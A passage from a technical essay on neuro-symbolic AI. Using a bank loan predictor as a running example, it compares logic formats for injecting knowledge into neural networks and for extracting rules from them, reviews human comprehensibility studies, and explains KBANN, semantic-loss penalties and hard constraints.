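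A rule with *v* variables has *n*ᵛ instances when there are *n* customers, so a bank with 1,000 customers gets a million instances of this two-variable rule. A rule with three variables, such as "*x* is linked to *z* if *x* guarantees *y*'s loan and *y* guarantees *z*'s", has a billion. Adding a customer also requires new instances.

Functions make the expansion endless. In the Horn clause about good standing, next(m) is the month after *m*, next(next(m)) is the month after that, and so on. The bank would have to stop at some month, perhaps the 360th, and the knowledge injected into the network would not cover later months.

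Recursive rules, which refer to themselves, cause a related problem even without functions. Suppose *x* is exposed to *z* if *x* guarantees *z*'s loan, or if *x* guarantees the loan of someone who is exposed to *z*. Applying this rule may require following a chain of guarantees of any length, but most networks have no loops and pass information forward through a fixed number of layers. A network built to follow three links would miss a risk four links away. Ciatto and colleagues attribute the scarcity of methods that handle recursion to this lack of loops. In practice, a method that accepts first-order logic may therefore accept only the part with a manageable expansion.

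Software differs in how much it expands. Ferrante, Forti and Soldani (2026), in *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development*, compared nine well-documented frameworks:

- DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to logic programs with probabilities, gets a low rating for scalability, partly because of grounding.
- Logic Tensor Networks treat truth as a matter of degree and can check first-order formulas on batches of examples. They get a medium rating, since "for every" can still require checking many combinations.
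- Scallop uses a language similar to Datalog and selects which proofs to keep. It gets a high rating, but recursive programs may fail to terminate.

The ratings are judgements, because Ferrante and colleagues left benchmark tests for future work. Their overview also includes languages missing from the 2024 list. SLASH and NeurASP use answer-set programs. The rules in these programs can have exceptions ("approve unless there is evidence of a default"), and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that are consistent with each other. PYLON accepts constraints written in Python.

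### Expert knowledge is a source, not a language

Six of the seven formats are languages or families of languages, but the seventh, "expert knowledge", describes where the knowledge comes from, so a method can fit two categories. Ciatto and colleagues list KBANN under propositional logic, but its rules come from experts, so it would fit just as well under expert knowledge.

They define the category as knowledge that people, but not necessarily machines, can interpret, which conflicts with their requirement that injected knowledge be machine-readable. They avoid the conflict by having engineers first generate data from the knowledge. For example, a loan officer who cannot state a rule for spotting invented applications could still write 500 convincing fakes for the predictor to train on. The predictor would then receive only labelled examples, as in ordinary supervised learning, and nobody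 could measure its consistency with a rule that was never written down. "Knowledge supplied as generated data" would be a clearer name for the category, and KBANN's rules would then be classified only under propositional logic.

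## The shape and expressive power of extracted knowledge

Injection methods accept everything from single facts to full first-order logic, but extraction methods return a narrower range of results. Ciatto and colleagues describe those results by their shape and expressiveness. Shape is the layout, and they list four: rule list, decision tree, decision table and knowledge graph. Expressiveness is what a single statement can express, such as whether a condition can involve more than one feature.

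### Five descriptions of the loan predictor

It is possible to describe the loan predictor in at least five ways, all with a fidelity of 100%. A rule list needs three rules and a default:

1. If income and savings, approve.
2. If income and a guarantor, approve.
3. If savings and a guarantor, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision tree needs five tests and has six leaves, the endpoints where it gives a decision:

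- Income?
  - Yes: savings?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: guarantor? Approve if yes, refuse if no.
  - No: savings?
    - Yes: guarantor? Approve if yes, refuse if no.
    - No: refuse.

In a decision table, each numbered column is a rule, and a dash means that the value doesn't matter:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Savings | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
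| Guarantor | – | yes | no | yes | no | – |
| Decision | approve | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

The fourth description is the M-of-N rule "at least two of income, savings and guarantor". The fifth is an oblique rule, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold: approve if income + savings + guarantor > 1.5, counting each yes as 1.

The list, the tree and the table differ only in shape, because every condition in them tests a single yes/no feature. The M-of-N rule and the inequality have the same shape, a list with one rule, but differ in expressiveness. Shape and expressiveness also combine freely. For example, TREPAN builds trees whose questions are M-of-N rules.

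Most methods in the 2024 review return lists of propositional rules. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that lists are popular because they are simple to read and process, and that propositional rules are popular because an algorithm can build them one feature at a time.

### Converting lists, trees and tables

According to Ciatto and colleagues, lists, trees and tables differ mostly in syntax, since one can generally convert each into the others. In the loan tree, each path that ends in an approval becomes a rule, which gives "income and savings", "income, no savings and a guarantor" and "no income, savings and a guarantor". Dropping the unnecessary "no savings" and "no income" gives the same three rules as the list.

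Converting a tree to rules is fairly easy. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) shows that a tree with at most *L* tests on any path becomes at most 2^(*L*−1) rules with *L* conditions each. For the loan tree, the limit is four rules, and it needs only three. The paper adds that many rule sets of that size cannot be written as a tree of that depth.

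A decision tree can need far more leaves than an equivalent rule set has rules. Suppose a bank accepts applicants who hand in both documents from any of ten pairs, such as a payslip with a bank statement or a deed with a valuation, and no document belongs to two pairs. Ten rules with two conditions each express this policy. The bank refuses applicants who hand in exactly one document from every pair, which they can do in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A tree can refuse such an applicant only after finding the missing document in each pair. No two of these combinations lack the same ten documents, so each needs its own leaf, and the tree has at least 1,024 leaves for refusals alone.

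The order of rules can also affect their meaning. Ciatto and colleagues convert a small table with three yes/no inputs into this list: if Y then A, else if X and Z then C, else B. The list has three conditions, while the compact version of the table has nine filled cells. But the second rule assumes that the first did not apply, so "if X and Z then C" is wrong on its own when Y is true.

Some questions are also easier to answer with one form than another. An auditor might ask how many of the sixteen possible applications the bank approves. Every application ends at exactly one leaf of the tree, so the auditor can add up the approving leaves to get 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each rule in the list covers four applications, but adding those up gives 12, which is too high because applications with all three features fall under every rule and are counted three times. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche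 and Marquis compare logical forms by how compact they are and by which questions and changes a computer can handle efficiently with them. Adding those two properties to the 2024 scheme would tell a user more than shape alone.

The choice between lists and trees may hardly affect predictive performance. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares the two on 13 datasets, in a setting where a simple model handles the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box. With careful tuning and the same share of cases handled by the simple model, there was no evidence of a difference. On the three largest datasets, the gap never exceeded 0.4 percentage points.

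Calling the differences between the three shapes "mostly syntactic" is accurate for what they can express, and apparently for how well they predict, but misleading for their length, which readers notice first.

### One statement instead of hundreds

More expressive statements can save a lot of space. Suppose the bank moves to ten yes/no features and its new predictor approves anyone who has at least five of them. As an M-of-N rule, this takes one line. As a list of ordinary rules, it takes one for every set of five features:

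$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

None of the 252 is redundant, and together they contain 1,260 conditions.

A decision tree is no more compact. Approving an applicant with exactly five of the ten features requires checking that all five are present, so each of the 252 possible sets needs its own leaf. Refusing an applicant with exactly four requires checking that the other six are missing, which adds 210 leaves. The smallest tree therefore has 462 leaves.

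Much of that tree is repetition. After three yes answers and one no, the next step depends only on those counts and on which questions are left, but the tree has a separate branch for every order of the answers. A decision diagram is like a tree whose branches can rejoin, so it needs only 30 tests for the same rule. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues used both such diagrams and tables to display rules extracted from credit-scoring networks. The four shapes in the 2024 review do not include decision diagrams.

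With continuous features, oblique rules can save even more. Suppose a predictor approves anyone whose savings exceed their debts, and both amounts are spread evenly and independently between €0 and €10,000. Rules that test one feature at a time can only approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase, by setting a fixed savings threshold for each range of debts. With 25 ranges of €400 each, the best staircase is wrong for 1% of applicants. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 250 ranges.

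Ciatto and colleagues remark that all the logics currently used for extraction are essentially special cases of propositional logic. This is true in the sense that a comparison such as "savings exceed debts" can be treated as a single yes/no statement. But a person or an algorithm first has to discover that this comparison is the one that matters.

Lenders have long used similar statements under other names. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from an equation that predicts credit default and turn it into simpler forms. In their worked example, the risk depends on

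$$c \cdot \text{utilization}^{1.4} \cdot \text{months employed}^{-0.9} \cdot \text{age}^{-0.4}$$

where *c* is a positive constant and utilization is how much of the available credit a customer is using. The exponents give three warning signs: high utilization, a short time in employment and a low age. A tally counts the signs and flags anyone with at least two, which makes it an M-of-N rule. A scorecard gives them 5, 3 and 1 points, in proportion to the exponents, and flags anyone with at least 6, which makes it an oblique rule over yes/no conditions.

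The tally and the scorecard give the same result for seven of the eight possible combinations. They differ on young customers with a short time in employment and low utilization, who have two signs but only 4 points. The scorecard is equivalent to the rule "high utilization and at least one other sign". A plain M-of-N rule cannot express this because it gives all its conditions equal weight.

### Fuzzy rules and triplets

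In a fuzzy rule, conditions can be partly true. The bank could count an income as "high" to degree 0 at €2,000 a month and degree 1 at €3,000, rising linearly in between. An applicant with €2,600 then has a high income to degree 0.6. This avoids treating €2,299 and €2,301 as completely different. More than twenty of the methods in the 2024 table return fuzzy rules.

The drawback of fuzzy rules is that their wording alone doesn't determine the decision. For example, a bank might use the rule "if income is high and savings are high, approve" for an applicant who meets the two conditions to degrees 0.6 and 0.7. One common definition of "and" takes the smaller number, 0.6, and another multiplies them to get 0.42. If the bank approves at 0.5 or above, the applicant is approved under the first definition and refused under the second. To apply the rule, a reader would need to know which definition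 the bank uses and exactly what "high" means.

Triplets are the single facts that make up a knowledge graph, such as (Anna, guarantees, Ben). The 2024 table lists three extraction methods of this kind, all from 2021. "Triplet" is supposed to be a level of expressiveness and "knowledge graph" a shape, but here each implies the other, so the two dimensions record the same thing twice. (The table even has the two labels in each other's columns.)

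Triplets also fit poorly with the idea of a surrogate. Ciatto and colleagues say that knowledge extracted from a supervised predictor should express a function from inputs to outputs. The triplet (Ben, has risk, high) gives the output for Ben, but it doesn't give one for Carla when she applies for a loan. To cover new applicants, the bank would need rules that derive new triplets from old ones.

### How well people understand each form

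The shape of extracted knowledge can affect how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. Its 51 participants, who were not experts, worked on credit applications, and decision tables came out best when the researchers measured the accuracy, speed and confidence of their answers.

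Other experiments have favoured trees. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, discuss two that used experts. One, from 1992, measured only accuracy, and the other, from 2011, measured how understandable the models seemed. Differences in participants and in what the researchers measured could explain the disagreement, so we can't safely conclude that tables are best for everyone.

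Booth and colleagues ran their own experiment with 25 people recruited at a university. Simple agents drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game, and the researchers described the agents' behaviour in eight logical forms, written as indented English bullet points. One was the form of the bank's three rules, an "or" of several "and"s, which many researchers assume is the easiest to read. Each participant answered 60 questions about whether an agent would take a certain action. The researchers made some agents behave foolishly so that participants could not rely on common sense alone.

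Participants got 92.6% of the answers right and took 32.5 seconds on average. The supposedly easiest form had no significant effect on accuracy, time or confidence. Larger formulas took longer and lowered confidence but did not significantly affect accuracy. The subject affected all three measures. Of the 25 participants, 23 complained about the phrase "none of", and one said they hated negatives.

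With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between forms, and some of the differences it found may be spurious. Booth and colleagues tested six logical properties against three measures. Three of the eighteen tests were significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.046, but about one would be expected by chance. The result on size also applies only to formulas that people were willing to read. The researchers dropped two other forms because participants in pilot sessions would not engage with such long formulas.

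A much larger experiment compared trees with weighted sums, which are close to oblique rules. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained one network to grade wine and another to sort mushrooms, each using six features. They then showed 340 people a decision tree, a list of weights, or a mixture of the two as a surrogate for one of the networks. The participants had to predict the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the surrogate in view and sometimes from memory. In another 40 cases, they had to change one feature to change the network's answer.

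| Task | Correct with a tree | Correct with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, predicting with the surrogate in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, predicting from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine, changing the answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Trees did better on mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, and weights did better on wine. People who had studied a tree did much worse when they could no longer see it, while those who had studied weights did about as well from memory. Whether the tree was two or three questions deep made no significant difference. The bank might therefore choose a tree if loan officers can keep a manual open on their desks, and weights if they have to remember how the predictor behaves.

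These participants had also passed a short comprehension check. The researchers excluded another 300 people after that check, nearly half of everyone they recruited, so a typical customer might find either form harder than these participants did.

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed their simplified forms to finance and risk professionals and AI researchers. These readers found simpler versions easier to read, but their preferred form varied with their professional background. Together, the studies do not show that any one form is best, and Stan and colleagues found few experiments with human participants among the 273 studies they reviewed.

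### Rule count, rule length and fidelity

Two results with the same shape can differ enormously in size. The loan tree has five tests, and the Pong tree that VIPER extracted has 384. A count of rules or tests is therefore more useful than the name of the shape, but what to count is not obvious:

| Description of the loan predictor | Rules or leaves | Conditions written down |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 3, plus a default | 6 |
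| Decision tree | 6 | 5 |
| Decision table | 6 | 16 |
| M-of-N rule | 1 | 3 |
| Oblique rule | 1 | 3, each with a weight |

The table has more than three times as many conditions as the tree, yet tables did best in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, perhaps because people can find the right column without reading the others. A form can be easy to apply to one applicant but hard to understand as a whole. Classifying an applicant with the 462-leaf tree for the 5-of-10 rule takes at most ten questions, and about eight on average, so a loan officer could use it without much trouble. But hardly anyone could tell from looking at the tree that it means "at least five of ten".

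Counting rules also favours expressive statements too much. The loan-default equation of Lumadjeng and colleagues is a single formula, so it counts as one rule, but it multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own power. As they point out, the equation is fully visible but still cumbersome to inspect and communicate.

A shorter description usually costs some fidelity. Suppose the bank wants ordinary rules for its 5-of-10 predictor but finds 252 too many. It could ignore some features and lower the required number accordingly. If all 1,024 possible applications count equally, the result is:

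| Surrogate | Ordinary rules needed | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 features | 10 | 3 | 75.0% |
| At least 4 of 7 features | 35 | 4 | 80.9% |
| At least 5 of 9 features | 126 | 5 | 87.7% |
| At least 5 of 10 features | 252 | 5 | 100% |

Increasing the number of rules from 10 to 35 raises fidelity by about six percentage points, and perfect fidelity requires another 217 rules. Each of the four surrogates fits on one line when written as an M-of-N rule, so the bank would have no reason to accept less than 100% fidelity. The trade-off between size and fidelity therefore depends on the expressiveness of the rule format as well as on the predictor.

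Measurements on real data show the same kind of trade-off. On the MAGIC particle-physics task, ECLAIRE was two percentage points more faithful than the pedagogical baseline, but it required about 170 extra rules for each of those points.

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured what is lost as an equation is simplified step by step. Across four financial datasets, little was lost when they removed the features with the smallest exponents. They cut a 42-feature equation to seven features and then kept only the direction of each effect, which gave a rule of the form "predict default when total interest received and time since last payment are high" and certain other amounts are low. Such changes could reduce fidelity faster than predictive performance, because the changed decisions may be improvements as often as mistakes. If a simpler rule changes ten decisions in a hundred, correcting five and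 spoiling five, accuracy stays the same while fidelity drops to 90%.

They also show how to estimate the loss in advance. Their measure of fidelity, Kendall's τ, compares how two scores rank applicants by risk: 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a rule that keeps all *r* features but replaces each exponent β*ⱼ* with +1 or −1, the estimate is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_j |\beta_j|}{\sqrt{r\sum_j \beta_j^2}}$$

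This version assumes that the logarithms of the features are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally spread, while the original formula allows for correlations and unequal spreads. With the exponents from the credit example, 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4, ρ is about 0.91 and τ about 0.73, so 86% of customer pairs stay in the same order. If the three exponents were the same size, τ would be 1 and the simplification would not change the order. It changes the order of more pairs the more a few features dominate.

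### Automata, clauses and programs

The four shapes suit predictors that take in a fixed row of features. They are a poor fit for the recurrent network that reads a borrower's monthly payments and gives a warning after two missed payments in a row. Suppose the warning, once given, stays on. An automaton with three states describes this completely:

| Current state | After a payment | After a missed payment |
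|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Up to date | One missed |
| One missed | Up to date | Warning |
| Warning | Warning | Warning |

Propositional rules have to name each pair of consecutive months, as in "if January and February were missed, warn" and "if February and March were missed, warn". A 30-year loan has 360 payments, so it needs 359 such rules. A longer loan needs more, while the same automaton works for a loan of any length.

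A first-order clause is just as short, because it can use a variable for the month:

warning(x) ← missed(x, m), missed(x, next(m))

Under this rule, borrower *x* gets a warning if, for some month *m*, *x* missed the payments for *m* and the month after it.

Programs can also count. If a network warns after any three missed payments, consecutive or not, the program adds one for each missed payment and checks whether the total has reached three. Propositional rules for 360 payments would need one rule for every set of three payments, or 7,711,320 rules. An automaton needs four states. Changing the limit to 30 means editing one number in the program, while the automaton grows to 31 states.

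As with the languages for injection, this flexibility makes extracted knowledge harder to check. A computer can always check whether two automata, or two propositional rule lists, give the same answers on every input, but no procedure can do this for all programs.

Ciatto and colleagues note that extraction methods are far from using the full power of first-order logic. This matters little for tabular data. Every condition in the loan rules, for instance, is about the same applicant, so a variable for other people or other months would have nothing to refer to. Variables become useful when the predictor reads sequences or graphs, but very few methods in the 2024 table work with such predictors.

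Stan and colleagues cover a wider range of outputs, including simple code and mathematical expressions that reproduce a network's results. Rule sets and trees are still the most common outputs in their collection, but logic and programs are increasingly used in language processing and planning. Equations like the one for credit default would not fit any of the four shapes in the 2024 review either.

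### Free text as a surrogate

Ciatto and colleagues require extracted knowledge to work as a predictor. They accept plain text as extracted knowledge because they allow a person, instead of a program, to apply it to new cases.

That works only if different people read the text in the same way. Suppose the explanation of the loan predictor is "savings and guarantors count in an applicant's favour". This is true but leaves out how much they count. One loan officer might approve anyone who has either, and another might insist on both. Each officer would agree with the predictor on 75% of the sixteen possible applications, but they would agree with each other on only 50%. The explanation's fidelity therefore depends on who applies it.

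One can still measure how well people predict the original model's answers after reading an explanation, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did. Their results suggest that some fidelity is lost even when the explanation is formal. They chose the test cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. Participants who could consult the tree matched the network in only 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases. Following the tree without mistakes would have given them 90%, so they fell short of the tree's own fidelity by about 11 and 15 percentage points. With free text, this combined score is the only one available, so one cannot tell how much of the error comes from the text and how much from the reader.

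Stan and colleagues list the checking of model-generated explanations as one of the field's open problems. Extracted rules can be made readable more simply, by translating them with fixed substitutions. Booth and colleagues turned logical formulas into English bullet points this way, for example writing "none of" for a negated "or". A computer can apply the formula and measure its fidelity on any number of cases, while people read the English version.

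## How knowledge enters a predictor

Suppose the bank is about to train a new predictor and wants it to follow a rule its loan officers already use, that applicants with steady income and savings are approved. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish three strategies it could use: structuring the network to mirror the rule, penalizing violations during training, or embedding the rule in the network's numeric input.

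Later papers use the same division with slightly different names. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, call the strategies structural constraining, loss constraining and embedding. Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Stop replacing salt with sugar!*, call them structure-based, loss-based and embedding-based techniques.

### Building a unit for the rule

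KBANN, the program that turns experts' rules into a network, is the classic example of structuring. Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe the method in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. Each rule gets a unit. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and a condition that must be false gets −4. If *P* conditions must be true, the unit's threshold is 4(*P* − ½). The loan rule has two conditions that must be true, so its threshold is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

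The unit's output rises smoothly around the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1:

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4x_1+4x_2-6)}}$$

The output is 0.88 for an applicant with both income and savings, 0.12 for an applicant with only one, and 0.002 for an applicant with neither. Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 because it worked well in practice. Doubling the weights and the threshold would change the first two outputs to 0.98 and 0.02.

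If the bank also has the rule "a guarantor and an earlier loan imply approval", KBANN builds a second unit of the same kind and a third that switches on when either of the first two does. The third unit has weights of 4 and a threshold of 2. A single unit connected to all four inputs would approve people whom neither rule covers, because income plus a guarantor would give the same sum as income plus savings.

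The first rule leaves open what happens to applicants without savings, but its unit refuses them, because KBANN treats any conclusion it can't derive as false. Someone with an income and a guarantor but no savings is therefore refused at first.

KBANN adds the inputs that the rules do not mention and connects them with weights of zero, so that the network can learn what the rules leave out. The user can also ask for extra hidden units. KBANN then adds a random number to every weight to avoid symmetry problems during training. These numbers are too small to change any decision.

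### How training can undo the rule

The next step is to train the network on past cases with backpropagation, the standard method, which changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinary training treats the 4s and the 6 like any other numbers. Suppose the first two past applicants had an income and savings but nothing else, and the bank refused both. With a step size of 0.5, the unit changes as follows:

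| | Weight on income | Weight on savings | Threshold | Output for income and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| After the first refusal | 3.56 | 3.56 | 6.44 | 0.66 |
| After the second refusal | 3.23 | 3.23 | 6.77 | 0.42 |

The output is now below one half, so two cases have been enough to reverse the rule.

The calculation uses cross-entropy, the measure of error that Towell and Shavlik adopted. A network built from rules starts with confident answers, and training with the more usual squared error hardly changes a confident answer even when it is wrong. For the first refusal, cross-entropy with natural logarithms gives a correction about nine times as large as squared error does. This makes it easier for training to repair bad rules, but also to lose good ones.

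Towell and Shavlik describe two ways to protect a rule. In one of their networks, they froze the units that only hold definitions, such as "Y means C or T", so that training could not change them. The other way is to add a penalty for moving a weight ω away from its starting value ω₀:

$$\lambda\sum_{\omega}\frac{(\omega-\omega_0)^2}{1+(\omega-\omega_0)^2}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ, and moving it by 4 adds 0.94λ. The penalty discourages small drifts, but it never exceeds λ for any one weight, which limits the penalty for abandoning a rule. Towell and Shavlik did not use this penalty in the experiments they report.

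Freezing the loan unit would preserve the rule only if that unit made the final decision. If it passed its output to another unit that was not frozen, training might change the second unit so that this output no longer affected the decision.

### What the rules contributed on DNA

KBANN was designed to let training override the rules. On the task of finding promoters, the rules from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples, so a network that stayed perfectly consistent with those rules would have missed every promoter.

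The rules still helped a lot. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 examples for testing and trained KBANN and an ordinary network on growing subsets of the other 80. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower on small subsets and about four points lower with all 80. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, compared with more than 50 for the ordinary network.

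KBANN was also at least five points better than two systems that revise the rules without turning them into a network. Part of that lead came from backpropagation, which did better on this task than the learning algorithms used in the other two systems. But KBANN also improved on backpropagation by more than those systems improved on their own algorithms.

KBANN did less well on splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts pieces out of the copy of a gene. It again led by about 20 points on small training sets, but with nearly 2,400 examples it was two points behind the ordinary network, so rules seem to help most when examples are scarce. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution of a different kind.

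In their main comparison, KBANN beat six other learning algorithms on both tasks, but its lead over the ordinary network on splice junctions was marginal and depended on how they counted errors. They repeated the test with the examples in eleven different orders. When they used a plain average of the error rates instead of their more elaborate count, KBANN was 1.2 points behind the ordinary network at the same training size.

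Towell and Shavlik also tested whether KBANN's performance came from the layout of the network or its starting weights. Networks with KBANN's layout but random weights were slower to train and less accurate than KBANN, and no more accurate than ordinary networks. In another test, they connected ordinary networks only to the inputs that the rules mention, then restored the missing links a few at a time. The best of these networks beat the fully connected network but was significantly worse than KBANN. They concluded that KBANN needs both the layout and the weights. "Structuring" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what KBANN does, since the structure alone brought no measurable benefit.

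Finally, they deliberately damaged the promoter rules. KBANN still outperformed the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two existing ones, and it could lose about 10% of its rules and still do better. It did worse than the ordinary network when they reversed 30% of the conditions, so that "must be true" became "must be false". A bank that isn't sure whether a condition matters should probably include it, but a reversed condition can be worse than no rule.

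### Penalising violations

Guided learning can leave the network's layout alone. It changes what training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda L_{\text{sym}}$$

*L* measures disagreement with the past cases, *L*sym measures how badly the outputs break the rule, and λ sets how much the rule counts.

There are several ways to define *L*sym. The semantic loss, from Xu and colleagues (2018), treats each output as a probability and asks how likely it is that a random draw from those probabilities satisfies the rule:

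$$L_{\text{sym}} = -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

Here α is the rule, *p*ᵢ is the probability that statement *i* is true, and the sum covers every combination *x* of true and false that satisfies α. If the bank knows that an applicant has an income and savings, and the network predicts only approval, with probability *p*, the formula reduces to −log *p*. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. For applicants who lack an income or savings, the loss is always zero.

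Now suppose the network reads an applicant's documents and predicts all three things: income, savings and approval. Only one of the eight combinations breaks the rule, namely income and savings without approval. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of satisfying the rule is

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.64

and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.45. Raising the approval probability to 0.95 would reduce it to 0.04. But so would lowering the income probability to 0.1. The network can satisfy the rule by failing to recognise payslips, and only the other part of the loss, which compares its outputs with the true incomes, discourages this.

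The wording of the rule does not affect the semantic loss. "Nobody with income and savings is refused" allows the same seven combinations, so its loss is the same.

Other penalties can disagree about whether there is any violation. Scaraggi and colleagues note that fuzzy logic needs numerical functions in place of "and" and "implies". One common choice measures the violation of the loan rule as

max(0, income + savings − 1 − approval)

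With income and savings at 0.5 and approval at 0, the fuzzy penalty is 0, while the semantic loss is 0.29. Calling both methods guided learning hides this difference. But the fuzzy penalty is easier to calculate. With many statements, the sum in the semantic loss becomes too long to write out, so large problems need a more compact calculation.

The bank can compute both penalties without knowing the correct decision, so it can apply them to applications with unknown outcomes, or even to invented ones. This is useful if few past applicants had both an income and savings.

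### When past cases outweigh the rule

A penalty makes violations costly but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the bank refused 60% of past applicants who had an income and savings, and the network gives all of them the same approval probability *p*. With the semantic loss, the average loss for these applicants is

$$-0.4\ln p - 0.6\ln(1-p) - \lambda\ln p$$

The first two terms come from the past decisions and the third from the rule. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *p*:

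$$p = \frac{0.4+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| λ | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | refuse |
| 0.1 | 45% | refuse |
| 0.2 | 50% | tie |
| 0.5 | 60% | approve |
| 1 | 70% | approve |
| 5 | 90% | approve |

The rule wins only when λ exceeds 0.2. More generally, if the bank refused a share *q* of the matching applicants, λ must exceed 2*q* − 1.

A λ of 0.3 can still be too low, because the network can also take the other inputs into account. Suppose three quarters of the matching applicants had no guarantor and the bank refused 70% of them, while it refused 30% of the rest. The overall refusal rate is still 60%, but λ now has to exceed 0.4 for the group without a guarantor. At 0.3, the network gives these applicants an approval probability of 46% and refuses them all. It gives those with a guarantor 77%, so the rule holds for only a quarter of the applicants it covers.

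By the same formula, any λ above 1 would outweigh even unanimous refusals. Choosing a large λ is still not entirely safe for the bank, because the formula assumes that the network can adjust its output for each kind of applicant separately. In a real network, the same weights serve all applicants, and two rules may require opposite changes to those weights. Stan and colleagues list both loss-weighting and conflicting prior knowledge among the typical pitfalls of deployment.

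The penalty also applies only to the inputs that the bank uses in training. With sixteen possible applications, the bank can include all four that match the rule. If income is a number instead of a yes/no answer, there are too many possible applications to include. A network that satisfies the rule for every income in the training data may still violate it for an applicant who earns twice as much as anyone in that data.

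### Making violations impossible

The bank could instead add a final step that replaces the network's approval probability *p* with

$$\max\left(p,\ \min(x_1,x_2)\right)$$

If an applicant has both an income and savings, the smaller of the two inputs is 1, so the result is 1 whatever the network computed. For everyone else, the result is still *p*. This is a hard constraint, so no set of past cases can override it. Unlike a penalty, which is a soft constraint, it has no λ to choose.

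However, a mistaken rule does its full damage. If the bank had good reasons for those refusals, the new predictor misclassifies 60% of the applicants the rule covers. A predictor that ignored the rule and refused them all would misclassify 40%.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) build a step of this kind into networks that predict several labels at once. Suppose the document-reading network scores income at 0.9, savings at 0.8 and approval at 0.3. The step raises approval to 0.8, the lower of the other two scores. Approval can then never score below both of its conditions, so if all three labels have the same cut-off, the network cannot output "income, savings, refused".

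This guarantee covers only how the outputs relate to each other, so they can still be wrong about the applicant. If the network misreads a payslip and outputs 0.1 for income, the step leaves approval at 0.3. The bank then refuses someone who has an income and savings, even though the outputs are consistent with the rule.

Training such a network with an ordinary loss can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the bank approved an applicant with no savings because of a guarantor, and the network wrongly gives savings a score of 0.8. The final approval score now comes from the savings score. An ordinary loss would push the approval score higher, which the network can achieve by raising the incorrect savings score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss to prevent this, which is presumably why the 2024 table lists their method under both structuring and guided learning.

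It is also possible to enforce a rule during training without adding anything to the network. For a predictor with one unit, four weights and a threshold θ, the loan rule holds for every applicant exactly when

$$w_1 + w_2 + \min(0,w_3) + \min(0,w_4) > \theta$$

The left side is the lowest sum that an applicant with income and savings can have. After each training step, the bank can check this inequality and lower the threshold θ if the inequality doesn't hold. In the example with two refusals, the weights on income and savings add up to 6.46 and the threshold is 6.77, so the bank would lower θ to just under 6.46. A deep network has no such short test, although interval analysis like Thrun's can sometimes prove that a rule holds.

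The injection strategy does not determine whether a rule is certain to hold. In KBANN, structuring leaves the rule open to change, but structuring can also make a rule binding through a final step. A change to the training procedure can add a soft constraint, such as a penalty, or a hard one, such as an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Ciatto and colleagues' definition of injection covers both. Whether the constraint is hard or soft probably matters more than the strategy to a credit officer who has to promise a regulator that the bank will follow a policy, so it should have its own column.

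### Turning knowledge into input

The simplest way to embed the loan rule is to give the predictor a fifth input that is 1 when an applicant has both an income and savings, and 0 otherwise. Training then sets this input's weight. If the bank refused most applicants with both, the weight may end up near zero or even negative, so this method does not guarantee that the predictor follows the rule.

Kondylidis and colleagues used embedding for an agent that learns how a person substitutes ingredients in recipes, such as replacing butter with oil. The simplest version uses one-hot encoding for 6,632 ingredients, so butter is no more similar to margarine than to salt. To add knowledge, they extended each ingredient's array with 3,463 positions for categories from FoodOn, a knowledge graph about food. The category that matches an ingredient's name gets the value 1/4, the next broader category gets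 1/8, and so on. Ingredients from the same category have nonzero values in the same positions, so an example about one can help the agent with another.

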